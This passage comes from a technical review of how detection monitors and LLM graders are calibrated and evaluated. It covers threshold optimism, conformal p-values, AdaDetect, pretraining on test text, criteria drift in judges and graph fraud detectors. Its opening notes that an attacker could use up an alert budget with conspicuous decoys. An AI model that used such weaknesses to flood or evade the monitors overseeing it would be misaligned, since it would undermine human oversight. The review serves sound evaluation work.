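Under the budget, at most a fifth of a perfect monitor's alerts are right in the first batch, and it detects only 20% of the attacks in the second. Differences in detection rate between batches therefore mostly reflect changes in the number of attacks. The budget also removes a useful warning, since a wave of attacks multiplies the number of alerts by more than five with the fixed threshold but leaves it at 100 under the budget. An attacker who knows about the budget could use it up with 100 conspicuous decoys.

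A budget over a whole batch also delays flags, because an item in the top 100 at noon can drop out by midnight. Moon and colleagues therefore treat precision within such a budget as a retrospective measure of ranking, and estimate the daily workload by replaying alerts in time order.

### Choosing the threshold with the batch's labels

If the team also has labels for the batch, it can try many thresholds and keep the one that performs best. Some of that performance is luck, so the threshold will tend to perform worse on the next batch.

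Medical screening has the same problem. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, of whom 10% had major depression, and treated this pool as the whole population. They defined the best cut-off as the one with the highest Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. In the population, this was a score of 8 or more, with a detection rate of 80.4% and a false-positive rate of 18.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and found the best cut-off in each sample.

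| People in sample | Cases (about) | Detection rate overstated by | Youden index overstated by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points | 7.0 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points | 4.6 points |
| 500 | 50 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |

The third column compares each sample's detection rate with the population's at a cut-off of 8, so it doesn't measure optimism exactly. A cut-off of 6 would give a higher detection rate in the population too, with more false positives. The last column, calculated from Levis and colleagues' figures, avoids this problem because no cut-off has a higher index in the population than 8 does. Any excess over the population's index at 8 must therefore be optimism. In samples of 100 people, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21. When Levis and colleagues instead used a cut-off of 8 in every sample, the average detection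 rate was within 0.8 points of the population's at every sample size.

The number of options also matters. Suppose a team compares several versions of a monitor and reports the one that detects the most attacks in the batch. All the versions have the same false-positive rate and a true detection rate of exactly 80%, and their misses are independent of one another. The table shows the average optimism in percentage points, calculated from the binomial distribution.

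| Versions tried | 20 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 17.1 | 8.5 | 2.8 |

Optimism grows slowly with the number of versions and falls roughly with the square root of the number of attacks. A large batch does not help if attacks are rare, so 100,000 conversations with 20 attacks belong in the first column. The table overstates optimism for thresholds on a single score, because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same items and trying fifty of them is equivalent to far fewer independent tries. If some versions are better than others, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference.

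Moon and colleagues tried to separate luck from real improvement in 160 trained intrusion detectors, in four groups of 40. Each detector had seven checkpoints saved at successive stages of training. They scored each checkpoint by the share of attack campaigns it found at each level of precision, averaged over those levels. Choosing each detector's checkpoint with the test labels, instead of taking the last one, raised this score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check whether earlier checkpoints were generally better, they also chose each detector's checkpoint by the average test scores of the other 39 detectors in its group. The resulting averages were within 0.04 of those for the last checkpoint. Most of the gain therefore came from picking the checkpoint that happened to suit one detector on those labels. They could measure only the protocol gap because they had no fresh attacks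 to test on.

### Conformal p-values

The ranking argument for thresholds also gives each item its own measure of evidence. A conformal p-value compares a test item with ℓ benign calibration items:

p = (1 + number of calibration items that score at least as high)/(ℓ + 1).

If 4 of 1,000 calibration items score at least as high as a test conversation, the conversation's p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.5%. For a benign item exchangeable with the calibration items, the chance of a p-value of α or less is at most α. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores and however accurate the classifier is.

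Flagging every item with a p-value of 1% or less limits the false-positive rate, but reviewers may care more about what share of their flags are false. In the Monday example from the first section, a false-positive rate of 1% meant that 99 of 179 flags were false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when nothing is flagged.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this rate by choosing the threshold from the whole batch. For m test items and a target α, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the rth p-value is at most αr/m, and flags the first r items. With conformal p-values, this is equivalent to comparing how many calibration items and test items score above each threshold. Suppose 4 of 1,000 calibration items and 60 of 1,000 test items score above some threshold. The estimate is then that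 about 5 of the 60 are benign (the formula adds one to the calibration count). That is about 8%, so a team with a 10% target can flag all 60. The procedure uses the lowest threshold that meets the target, so the number of alerts grows when there are more attacks.

All the p-values share one calibration sample, so they are not independent. If that sample happens to contain few high scores, every test item looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence. The rate is at most α times the benign share of the batch.

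Some methods lose their error guarantees because of this dependence among the p-values. One is Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, which a team might use to check whether a batch contains any harmful items. Bates and colleagues showed that with three times as many test items as calibration items, the test's nominal 5% chance of a false alarm becomes 20.5% in large samples. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, it is at least 71.7%.

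### AdaDetect

The proof by Bates and colleagues covers scores learned from separate benign data. A monitor that learns its score this way cannot learn what today's attacks look like. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced AdaDetect in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*. It learns the score partly from the batch and keeps the guarantee on the false discovery rate. Their main experiments used 5,000 benign items and 1,000 test items.

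1. Split the benign items into 4,000 reference items and 1,000 calibration items.
2. Mix the calibration items with the test items, and hide from the learner which is which.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the 4,000 reference items from the 2,000 mixed ones.
4. Score each mixed item by the classifier's estimate of the probability that it belongs to the mixture.
5. Reveal which items are which, and compute each test item's conformal p-value from the 1,000 calibration scores.
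6. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at the target rate.

The classifier has no labelled attacks to learn from, but a good one still gives attacks higher scores, because attacks occur only in the mixture while benign items occur in both the mixture and the benign-only sample. Marandon and colleagues show that, even with benign items in the mixture, the ideal classifier for this task ranks items in the same order as the best possible score, which depends on how much more common each kind of item is among attacks than among benign items.

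The guarantee depends on symmetry, meaning that reordering the mixed items must leave the scoring function unchanged. The classifier may overfit badly and distort the score of every item it trained on, but it distorts benign test items and calibration items in the same way. If the benign items were exchangeable before scoring, their scores are exchangeable too, so a benign test item is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration items. The Mahalanobis monitor failed because its fit included only one of the two groups, whereas the classifier here trains on both.

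Small departures from symmetry remove the guarantee. In an astronomy experiment, Marandon and colleagues included a method that subtracts the benign sample's average from every star's measurements, then uses the same sample for calibration. They describe this as closer to current practice, but the proof does not cover it because the average was computed from the calibration stars but not the test stars.

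Teams can also tune the classifier this way. Marandon and colleagues run a rehearsal for each candidate setting, using part of the reference sample as the calibration items and the whole mixture of real calibration and test items as the test batch. They keep the setting that flags the most items. The guarantee still holds because the rehearsal treats the real calibration and test items identically. It does not cover choosing a setting by its results on labelled test items.

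The table gives average detection rates over 100 runs on six datasets, including card fraud (Credit card) and network intrusion (KDDCup99). In each run, 900 of the 1,000 test items were benign, and the target false discovery rate was 10%. The methods in the second column learned from benign items only and also used conformal p-values.

| Dataset | Best method that ignores the batch | AdaDetect with a random forest | Best version of AdaDetect |
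|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 99% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 85% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 48% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| MNIST digits | 3% | 3% | 93% |

No method's average share of false flags exceeded 10% on any dataset. On four of the six datasets, the protocol gap for the random forest was between 43 and 54 points. This is a real gain on the batch, made without using its labels. Part of it may come from the change of algorithm, since the methods that ignore the batch use a different type. The closest comparison is on MNIST, where both approaches used a convolutional neural network. AdaDetect detected 93% of the unfamiliar digits, compared with 3% for the version that learned from benign images alone.

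The last column shows the best version in hindsight, which a team without labels could not identify. On Musk and MNIST the random forest detected almost nothing even with access to the batch. Tuning a neural network by rehearsal raised its detection rate from 52% to 74% on the intrusion data but lowered it from 80% to 76% on card fraud.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A monitor that never flags anything has a false discovery rate of zero, so the guarantee does not ensure detection. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that a small calibration sample can rule out detection even when every attack outscores every benign item. With 1,000 calibration items, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. With 1,000 test items and a 10% target, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can accept that value only if it flags at least ten items. If the batch contains ten attacks, the procedure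 finds all ten. If it contains five, the expected detection rate is 3.1%, because the procedure can flag them only if about five benign test items also outscore the whole calibration sample, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 32.

With 1,000 calibration items, the minimum number of flags for Monday's 10,000 conversations would be 100, which equals the number of harmful conversations. With 10,000 calibration items, the minimum falls to ten. A team can check this minimum before collecting any labels. AUROC is again a poor guide. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that scores with the same AUROC can differ in detection by tens of percentage points.

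Rare attacks also make AdaDetect's classifier harder to train. Attacks made up 10% of its test batches, a much higher share than most monitors receive. Marandon and colleagues warn that when attacks are too sparse, a simpler method that learns from benign items alone may do better. Undetected attacks in the calibration sample also reduce detection, because they make the p-values too large, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains. If ten hidden attacks have the highest scores in a calibration sample of 1,000, a similar attack in the batch will typically score among them and get a p-value near 6/1,001. In the example with 1,000 test items, the procedure would then have to flag about 60 items, instead of ten, to flag that attack.

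The false discovery rate is also an average, over calibration samples as well as batches. In AdaDetect's experiments with the random forest, the share of false flags varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 to 10 percentage points. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, worked out how such errors cluster. The calibration scores divide the range of possible scores into ℓ + 1 gaps. The p-values of benign test items have the same joint distribution as colours drawn from an urn that starts with one ball for each gap, each a different colour. There is one draw per item, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. Each draw makes its colour more likely in later draws, so false flags tend to occur together.

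The first threshold in this section was set from 200 items, ten of which scored above it. The share it flags in the next 200 benign items has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the true rate. Gazin and colleagues use the urn to derive upper limits on the share of false flags in the batch at hand. These limits hold for all thresholds at once with a chosen probability. They also apply to scores learned from the mixture, as do the limits in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026).

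A team that uses one calibration sample for months has a further problem, because a sample that is unrepresentative by chance will distort the p-values for that whole period. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that raises the p-values so that they are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration samples, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration items, the smallest p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The minimum number of flags in the example with 1,000 test items then rises from ten to 46. The correction requires independent scores, so it does not cover scores learned from the mixture.

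AdaDetect's guarantee covers only the batch that went into the mixture, like the transductive guarantees in the previous section. If the team reuses Monday's classifier and threshold on Tuesday, an overfitted classifier would probably give Tuesday's benign conversations lower scores than Monday's, because it learned to recognise Monday's items individually. It would flag fewer benign conversations but could also miss more attacks. To keep the guarantee, the team has to retrain on each new batch. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) notes that even on one batch, the result depends on the random split of the benign items. If a team tried many splits and reported only the best result, that result would be too optimistic, like those in the previous tables.

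Finally, the benign items in the batch must resemble the calibration items. If a chatbot gains a new group of harmless users, their conversations appear only in the mixture, and AdaDetect learns to recognise them as it would an attack. A better classifier will flag more of them. Monitors that ignore the batch can also flag new kinds of benign input. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on six language models and found false-positive rates of 12% to 92% when the test included two benign sources absent from training. Recalibrating with 1% of the new benign data and 1% of the unsafe data lowered the rates to 4.1% or less, but this required labelled examples of both.

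## Text classifiers and language-model graders tuned on the text they judge

Developers who build a text classifier on a language model often train the model on extra unlabelled text before training it on labelled examples. If that text comes from the batch the classifier will judge, they have input access. Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark should allow this, and one large experiment has measured how much difference it makes.

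### The RAFT benchmark

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) introduced 11 classification tasks of the kind people give to research assistants, including finding hate speech in tweets and unfair clauses in terms of service. For each task, competitors receive 50 labelled examples and up to 5,000 unlabelled test texts, whose labels they predict. The rules encourage them to pretrain on the test texts, which means training the model to predict the words without using labels. The stated reason is that "unlabeled data are usually available in the applied setting".

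That reason applies to a team that refits its classifier for every batch, but a frozen classifier also has to work on texts outside its tuning data.

In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) cites two objections to this practice. Gururangan and colleagues (2020) discounted another study's higher score on film reviews because that study had trained its word vectors on the test set. Jacovi and colleagues (2023) argued that releasing test texts can compromise a benchmark even if the labels stay hidden.

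RAFT tries to prevent label access by keeping the test labels private and scoring submissions only once a week, to limit what competitors can learn by submitting repeatedly. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reported the first score above RAFT's crowdsourced human baseline (75.8% against 73.5%) and described peeking at the test set as impossible. Alex and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the labels for nine of the 11 datasets are public elsewhere, although finding them takes some work and the organisers discourage it.

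### Dubey's experiment

Dubey tested pretraining on test text with 25 English classification tasks, including spam, hate speech and news topics. From each dataset he drew three separate random samples: 50 or 100 labelled texts for training, n labelled texts for testing, and n further texts without labels, with n set to 50, 100, 200 or 500. He then built three classifiers, which differed only in what the language model read before it saw any labels:

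- no extra text
- the n independent texts
- the n test texts, without their labels

All three then learned from the same labelled examples and classified the same test texts. Dubey used two older language models, BERT and the smallest GPT-2, and repeated each draw 20 to 100 times, training 81,000 classifiers in total.

Pretraining on independent text raised mean accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the sample sizes. The table shows the further change in accuracy, in percentage points, from pretraining on the test texts instead.

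| Unlabelled texts (n) | BERT, 50 labels | BERT, 100 labels | GPT-2, 50 labels | GPT-2, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.19 | −0.08 | +0.18 | −0.05 |
| 100 | +0.18 | −0.37 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| 200 | −0.39 | +0.33 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| 500 | +0.48 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.21 |

Seven of the 16 changes are positive and nine are negative, and their average is less than 0.01 points. Averaging could hide effects that differ between tasks, so Dubey also looked at each task separately. Accuracy with the test text was higher on 12 tasks and lower on 13, in each case by less than a point, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

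Each entry is a protocol gap, but on average it also equals optimism, because the independent texts and the test texts are random draws from one source. A classifier pretrained on the test texts and tested on new ones should score the same, on average, as one pretrained on the independent texts and tested on the test texts. The gain of 2 to 6 points from pretraining should therefore carry over to new texts from the same source.

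Too little training on the test text could have hidden an effect, but the gain from pretraining makes that unlikely. Dubey also tested too much training by giving GPT-2 two passes over the unlabelled text instead of one. The model then predicted that text better but classified worse than with no extra pretraining. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the model was trained on the test texts or the independent ones.

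Dubey also tested a larger model, Mistral 7B, without any labelled training examples. Dubey trained it on prompts that contained the unlabelled texts, the instructions and the list of possible answers, then had it answer such prompts for 100 test texts per draw. This training improved accuracy, but training on the test prompts gave no advantage over training on independent ones. Joining several texts into one long training sequence, as developers often do in pretraining, did not change this result.

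The repeated draws were essential because a study with only one draw per task, as in an ordinary benchmark, could easily have reported either a benefit or a harm from using the test text. Dubey reran the analysis 500 times with one draw per task, using 100 labels and 500 test texts, and the benefit or harm was significant in 47% of the reruns.

Dubey also points out that benchmark scores could still mislead. Pretraining on a benchmark's texts might help a model only with texts of that kind, so it would outrank a model that had not read them without being any better at other work. For a monitor, this risk depends on the distribution shift between the benchmark and the monitor's own traffic.

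### Detectors of rare harm

Dubey measured accuracy, which can hide large changes in a monitor of rare harm. For example, a monitor might flag 0.5% of benign items in the batch it read and 1% of new ones. Its accuracy would drop by only about half a percentage point, similar to the largest entry in Dubey's table, but reviewers would receive twice as many false alarms.

The test sets were also too small to measure performance on rare events. At a base rate of 1%, 500 texts would contain about five harmful ones, and a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about five false alarms. Dubey's classifiers chose the most likely class, so the experiment did not test whether a threshold set on one batch would give the same false-positive rate on the next.

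The risk is probably greatest for monitors that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. Pretraining on a batch raises the probability the model assigns to its texts, so benign items in the batch could look more normal than new ones, as with the Mahalanobis monitor. One of Dubey's checks suggests that pretraining leaves traces of a dataset in a model's probabilities. On a news-topic task, he ran a published test for such traces. It flagged the Mistral model pretrained on the test texts (p = 0.015) but not the one pretrained on independent texts (p = 0.33), although their accuracies were statistically indistinguishable.

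The experiment also leaves out developers who read the test texts and adjust their system by hand, and methods that guess labels for the test texts and train on those guesses.

### Transductive and inductive scores in the same ranking

One method that guesses labels, the transductive support vector machine, chooses those that leave the widest gap between the two classes. In *Lost in Transduction*, Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani (2021) criticized researchers for ranking transductive methods against inductive ones as if the comparison were fair. One of their examples is a multilingual collection of product reviews that researchers use to compare classifiers intended for future reviews. Researchers had trained four of the published methods on translations of the test reviews.

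To see how much such access could matter, Moreo and colleagues made transductive versions of two inductive methods, SCL and DCI. Both methods adapt a classifier from one type of product or language to another. The table gives average accuracies.

| Change between training and test reviews | SCL, inductive | SCL, transductive | DCI, inductive | DCI, transductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product type (12 tasks) | 76.7% | 81.2% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
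| Language (9 tasks) | 74.6% | 79.8% | 82.3% | 82.9% |

Access to the test reviews raised accuracy by about 5 points for SCL and less than 1 point for DCI. On Japanese book reviews, however, it lowered accuracy by 8 points for SCL and 3 points for DCI. Moreo and colleagues consider the comparison unfair when the goal is a classifier for future reviews. The transductive versions were not scored on fresh reviews, so the gaps may partly reflect inflated scores.

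Gaps can be larger in few-shot image classification, where a system learns each new category from a few labelled pictures. Lazarou, Stathaki and Avrithis (2020), in *Iterative label cleaning for transductive and semi-supervised few-shot learning*, used the same image features under both protocols. With one labelled picture per category, accuracy on a standard benchmark was 56.3% when the system classified each test picture separately and 69.8% when it used all of them together. With five labelled pictures per category, the figures were 75.6% and 79.8%. In a ranking that mixed the two protocols, an algorithm could place higher because it had access to the other test pictures.

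Part of the gain also depended on a step in which Lazarou and colleagues treated all categories as equally common among the test pictures. Without this step, the transductive accuracy with one labelled picture was 65.6%, about 4 points lower. A team looking for rare misuse cannot assume that half its traffic is harmful, so it would need to estimate the base rate from the batch.

### Choosing a classifier when the base rate has changed

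Teams usually choose a classifier's settings by its accuracy on labelled validation data. Those settings can be wrong for a batch where harm is much rarer than in the validation data. In *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) instead choose the settings separately for each batch, using its unlabelled items.

Their method assumes that the share of harmful items changes while harmful and benign items each look the same as before. A classifier's detection rate d and its true-negative rate s, the share of benign items it leaves unflagged, then stay constant. Volpi and colleagues show that if the harmful share is p in the validation data and q in the batch, validation accuracy exceeds batch accuracy by (p − q)(d − s).

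The Monday example from the first section shows how this can lead to a bad choice. Suppose half of the validation items are harmful, compared with 1% of Monday's conversations.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy on validation data | Accuracy on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 1% | 89.5% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 10% | 92.5% | 90.1% |

The lower threshold is more accurate on the validation data, but the higher one is far more accurate on Monday's conversations. The team can discover this without labelling any of them. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags 1.79% of the batch. If a share q of the batch is harmful, the classifier should flag 0.80q + 0.01(1 − q) of it. Setting this equal to 1.79% gives q = 1%, and the team can then calculate each threshold's accuracy at that base rate.

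Volpi and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this calculation. They train many candidate classifiers on half of the labelled data and use the other half to learn what errors each one makes. For each new batch, they estimate the class shares, then solve linear equations to estimate how many correct and incorrect predictions of each kind each candidate makes. They use the candidate with the highest estimated accuracy.

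They tested the transductive method on 29 datasets, few of which contain text. From each dataset they drew 1,000 artificial batches of 100 items, with the class shares chosen at random. The method's accuracy averaged 77.1%, compared with 74.5% for a single classifier chosen on the validation data. The benefit came mainly from batches whose class shares differed greatly from those in the training data. The method was more accurate on 15 datasets and less accurate on 12, and one dataset of German credit records accounted for over a third of the total gain.

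The gain on the batch is real, because Volpi and colleagues measured accuracy with true labels that played no part in the choice, and the candidates had not trained on the batch. The choice may not suit a later batch with different class shares, but the method makes a new choice for each batch. The chosen candidate's estimated accuracy would still be optimistic, like any score chosen as the best of many.

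Accuracy is a poor target for a monitor of rare harm, though. On Monday, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, which is better than either threshold in the table. A team could choose a threshold by another measure, since the estimated counts of correct and incorrect predictions are enough to calculate any of the usual ones.

The method can also fail without warning when attackers change tactics. If Monday's harmful conversations were of a new kind that the classifier detected only 40% of the time, it would flag 1.39% of the batch. The calculation, still using a detection rate of 80%, would then put the base rate at 0.5%, and the team would think there was less harm when its monitor was actually missing more of it.

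### Graders and criteria drift

Many teams use a language model as a grader, or judge. They give it written criteria, ask it to mark each output as acceptable or not, and compare its marks with those of human reviewers. In the experiments above, the correct labels were fixed before any tuning, but with a grader, people may still be deciding what counts as correct while they read the batch of outputs.

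Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners who tried EvalGen, a tool for building graders. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes several checks for each, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. The practitioners worked with 100 outputs from a model asked to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets.

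The practitioners revised their criteria as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some wanted new criteria after seeing a new type of bad output. Others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two of them initially failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Participants also went back and changed earlier grades. One gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with previous grades, despite not thinking it was bad.

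Criteria drift complicates the measurement of optimism, because the batch has shaped both the judge and the labels. Suppose a team tunes a judge on half of Monday's outputs and finds that it agrees with reviewers on the other half. This rules out overfitting to particular items, but the reviewers graded both halves by criteria shaped by Monday's outputs. On Tuesday, they may see new kinds of failure and change their criteria again. If agreement falls, the team could investigate why by having the reviewers grade Tuesday's outputs twice, once by Monday's written criteria and once by their current judgement.

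Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to a court of law, where standards keep developing as new cases arrive.

EvalGen's results screen is also an example of label access, because it shows how well the chosen checks agree with the same user marks that EvalGen used to choose them. In a separate test without the practitioners, the researchers used two datasets, one of 84 summaries of medical conversations and one of 100 product descriptions. For each, they gave EvalGen 16 graded outputs and then scored its checks on the full dataset, including those 16.

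EvalGen and SPADE, an automated tool that received the labels for every output, both caught 33% of the bad medical summaries. EvalGen caught 73% of the bad product descriptions, while SPADE caught only 49%. Both tools wrongly failed 10% of the good medical summaries and 39% of the good product descriptions. SPADE had many more labels than EvalGen but did no better, probably because people had chosen EvalGen's criteria, while SPADE had generated its own.

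### Tuning a judge's prompt

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a judge's agreement with people on both the outputs used to tune its prompt and new ones. The researchers rated 540 model outputs for faithfulness to the input data and used DeepSeek to revise the judge's prompt until its ratings were closer to theirs. They also rated 108 new outputs, selected in the same way. The table shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. It equals 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

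| Judge | Tuning items | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek | 0.555 | 0.350 |

The drop of 0.205 in DeepSeek's agreement is optimism, and the researchers suggest overfitting as the cause. They had tuned the prompt with DeepSeek, which may explain why Kimi's agreement held up. Chance could also account for part of the drop, because the comparison relies on one held-out sample of 108 items, and Dubey's reruns show how misleading a single split can be.

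Other studies provide less direct evidence. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge whose developers had 30 human-graded samples. They drew examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of them, and agreement on the other ten rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase is a protocol gap from same-source access, but ten samples are too few to estimate it precisely.

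*AutoRefine* (2026) tunes judges of code changes on what happened to those changes in a software workflow, treating the outcomes as noisy labels. It leaves an independent, representative audit of production labels to future work. Without that audit, better agreement with the outcomes does not necessarily mean better agreement with experts, because whether a code change is accepted depends on more than its quality.

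None of these studies isolates optimism for graders as Dubey did for classifiers, by repeating the draws and comparing arms that differ only in whether tuning used the test items. Suppose a team tests ten prompts on 100 items and keeps the best, and each prompt truly agrees with reviewers 80% of the time. By the earlier calculation for choosing among monitor versions, the team could overstate agreement by about 6 points, or by less if the prompts are small rewordings of one another.

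### Correcting a judge with labelled samples

A team can also leave the judge unchanged and correct its totals. Suppose a judge flags 6% of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers label a random 500 of the 10,000. Among those 500, the judge flags 30 and the reviewers flag 20. In the sample, the judge's rate is 2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole batch is 4%.

This correction works only if the team did not tune the judge on the same 500 outputs. If the team had rewritten the prompt until the judge also flagged 20 of them, the correction would be zero, even if the judge still flagged too many of the other outputs.

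*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a statistical model that uses human labels to convert an LLM judge's ratings into probabilities for the ratings people would give. The paper compares this model to Platt scaling, a common method that fits a logistic regression to a classifier's scores so that they work better as probabilities. The model can also test which features of an output are associated with disagreement between the judge and people. For example, a team could check whether its judge is too lenient with long answers.

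When labels are scarce, unlabelled items can make performance estimates more precise. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) evaluates several classifiers together by modelling the distribution of scores they give to each class of item, such as toxic and harmless comments. The method starts with a guess at the class of each unlabelled item, then alternates between updating the score distributions and revising the guesses. The final class probabilities replace the missing labels in calculating accuracy or AUROC.

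Shanmugam and colleagues fitted the method to 20, 50 or 100 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones, then checked its estimates against thousands of separate labelled items. Across tasks in healthcare, chemistry, text classification and content moderation, the error was 5.1 times smaller than with the labelled items alone. The separate items came from the same source as those used for fitting, so the main results do not cover distribution shift. They also did not test estimates of the detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

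## Graph-based fraud and abuse detectors trained with and without the test part of the graph

The text classifiers in the previous section used only the content of each item. Detectors of fraud, spam and bots often also use the links between items, such as payments between accounts or friendships between users. Training on a graph that includes the test accounts is another form of input access, because those accounts can change the detector even when their labels stay hidden.

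### How unlabelled test accounts affect training

A graph consists of nodes, such as accounts or transactions, and edges that link them. In each layer of a graph neural network, every node combines its own features with a summary of its neighbours' features. This step is called message passing. In GraphSAGE, a widely used design, each layer computes

h′(v) = σ(W · [h(v), average of h(u) over the neighbours u of v]).

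Here h(v) is the list of numbers that describes node v, the square brackets join two lists into one, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After three layers, a node's output depends on nodes up to three links away.

Suppose a platform trains a detector on labelled accounts from January and tests it on accounts from February. One January account has two neighbours: another January account with 2 user reports and a February account with 10. The neighbours' average is 6 reports if the training graph includes February and 2 if it doesn't. Including February therefore changes the detector's training input, even though the February account's label isn't used.

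Test nodes can also affect training when they have no links to training nodes. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature between layers by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The network computes both over all the nodes it processes together, so February accounts change the rescaled values of every January account. Developers often split a large graph into random mini-batches of nodes. If they draw these from the whole graph, test nodes affect training both as neighbours and through the batch's mean and standard deviation.

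Developers usually mask the loss, counting errors only on labelled training nodes. Masking keeps the test labels out of training, but test nodes can still affect it through links and batch normalisation. When the network computes its errors on the January accounts, the February features have already influenced its outputs.

Graph researchers have distinguished transductive from inductive training for about a decade. Planetoid, a 2016 method by Zhilin Yang, William Cohen and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, had transductive and inductive versions. In 2017, William Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE to handle nodes that were absent from training. But *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) reports that most standard datasets for classifying nodes provide only the transductive setting.

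### An experiment on Bitcoin transactions

*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Elliptic dataset, a graph of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions whose edges follow the flow of money between transactions. It labels 42,019 transactions as licit and 4,545 as illicit, such as those started by scammers or ransomware operators. The transactions fall into 49 time steps about two weeks apart.

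Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, used this dataset to compare the two protocols. Maganti trained the same three-layer GraphSAGE model under both, using the labels from steps 1 to 34, and tested it on steps 35 to 49. Every training pass processed the whole graph under one protocol, but only the part from the first 34 steps under the other. Both protocols were run with the same ten random seeds.

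| | Trained on the full graph | Trained on steps 1–34 only |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.294 | 0.689 |
| Precision | 18% | 71% |
| Detection rate | 76% | 67% |
| False-positive rate | 24% | 2% |
| AUROC | 0.846 | 0.928 |

The false-positive rates are calculated from the other figures and the test set, in which 1,083 of the 16,670 labelled transactions are illicit. Access to the test part of the graph during training lowered F1 by 39.5 points. The model with access caught slightly more illicit transactions but also flagged about twelve times as many licit ones. AUROC fell by only 8 points, so a better threshold might have recovered part of the lost F1.

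The 0.689 is probably too high as an estimate for future transactions. Maganti used the test labels to decide when to stop training, ending it once F1 on the test period had not improved for 40 passes. The input features were also scaled using labelled transactions from all periods. To check the effect of this, Maganti refitted the scaling on the training steps for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and F1 changed by only 0.003. However, decision trees use only the order of the values in each feature, which scaling doesn't change, so this result is weak evidence about neural networks.

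A hybrid model moved in the opposite direction. It gave a random forest the 165 original features of each transaction plus 256 features learned by GraphSAGE. The hybrid's F1 was 0.807 in an earlier draft, which trained GraphSAGE on the full graph, and 0.699 when GraphSAGE was trained on the earlier steps only. A random forest with just the original features scored about 0.82, so the learned features made the forest worse in both cases. The 0.807 is weak evidence that training on the full graph helped, because it came from earlier runs without matched seeds and the forest may have reached it by relying mostly on the original features.

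### Why access may have lowered the score

Maganti blames edges between training transactions and test-period transactions whose features had shifted. But Weber and colleagues state that no edges connect different time steps, and Maganti describes the dataset the same way. Messages from the test period therefore cannot reach a training transaction, however many layers the network has.

Batch normalisation is a more likely route for test data to influence training. Maganti's GraphSAGE applies it after each of its three message-passing layers, and the full-graph version computes the means and standard deviations over all 49 steps. The loss is masked and no edges connect different steps, so this is the only route left in the model as the paper describes it.

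Maganti also trained GraphSAGE with the real edges, with the same number of random edges, and with no edges, and got F1 scores of 0.290, 0.380 and 0.316. The paper describes these runs as inductive and concludes that the real edges are worse than random ones. But an inductive run with the real edges should score about 0.689, and the precision (18%), detection rate (76%) and AUROC (0.847) of the 0.290 run all match those of the model trained on the full graph.

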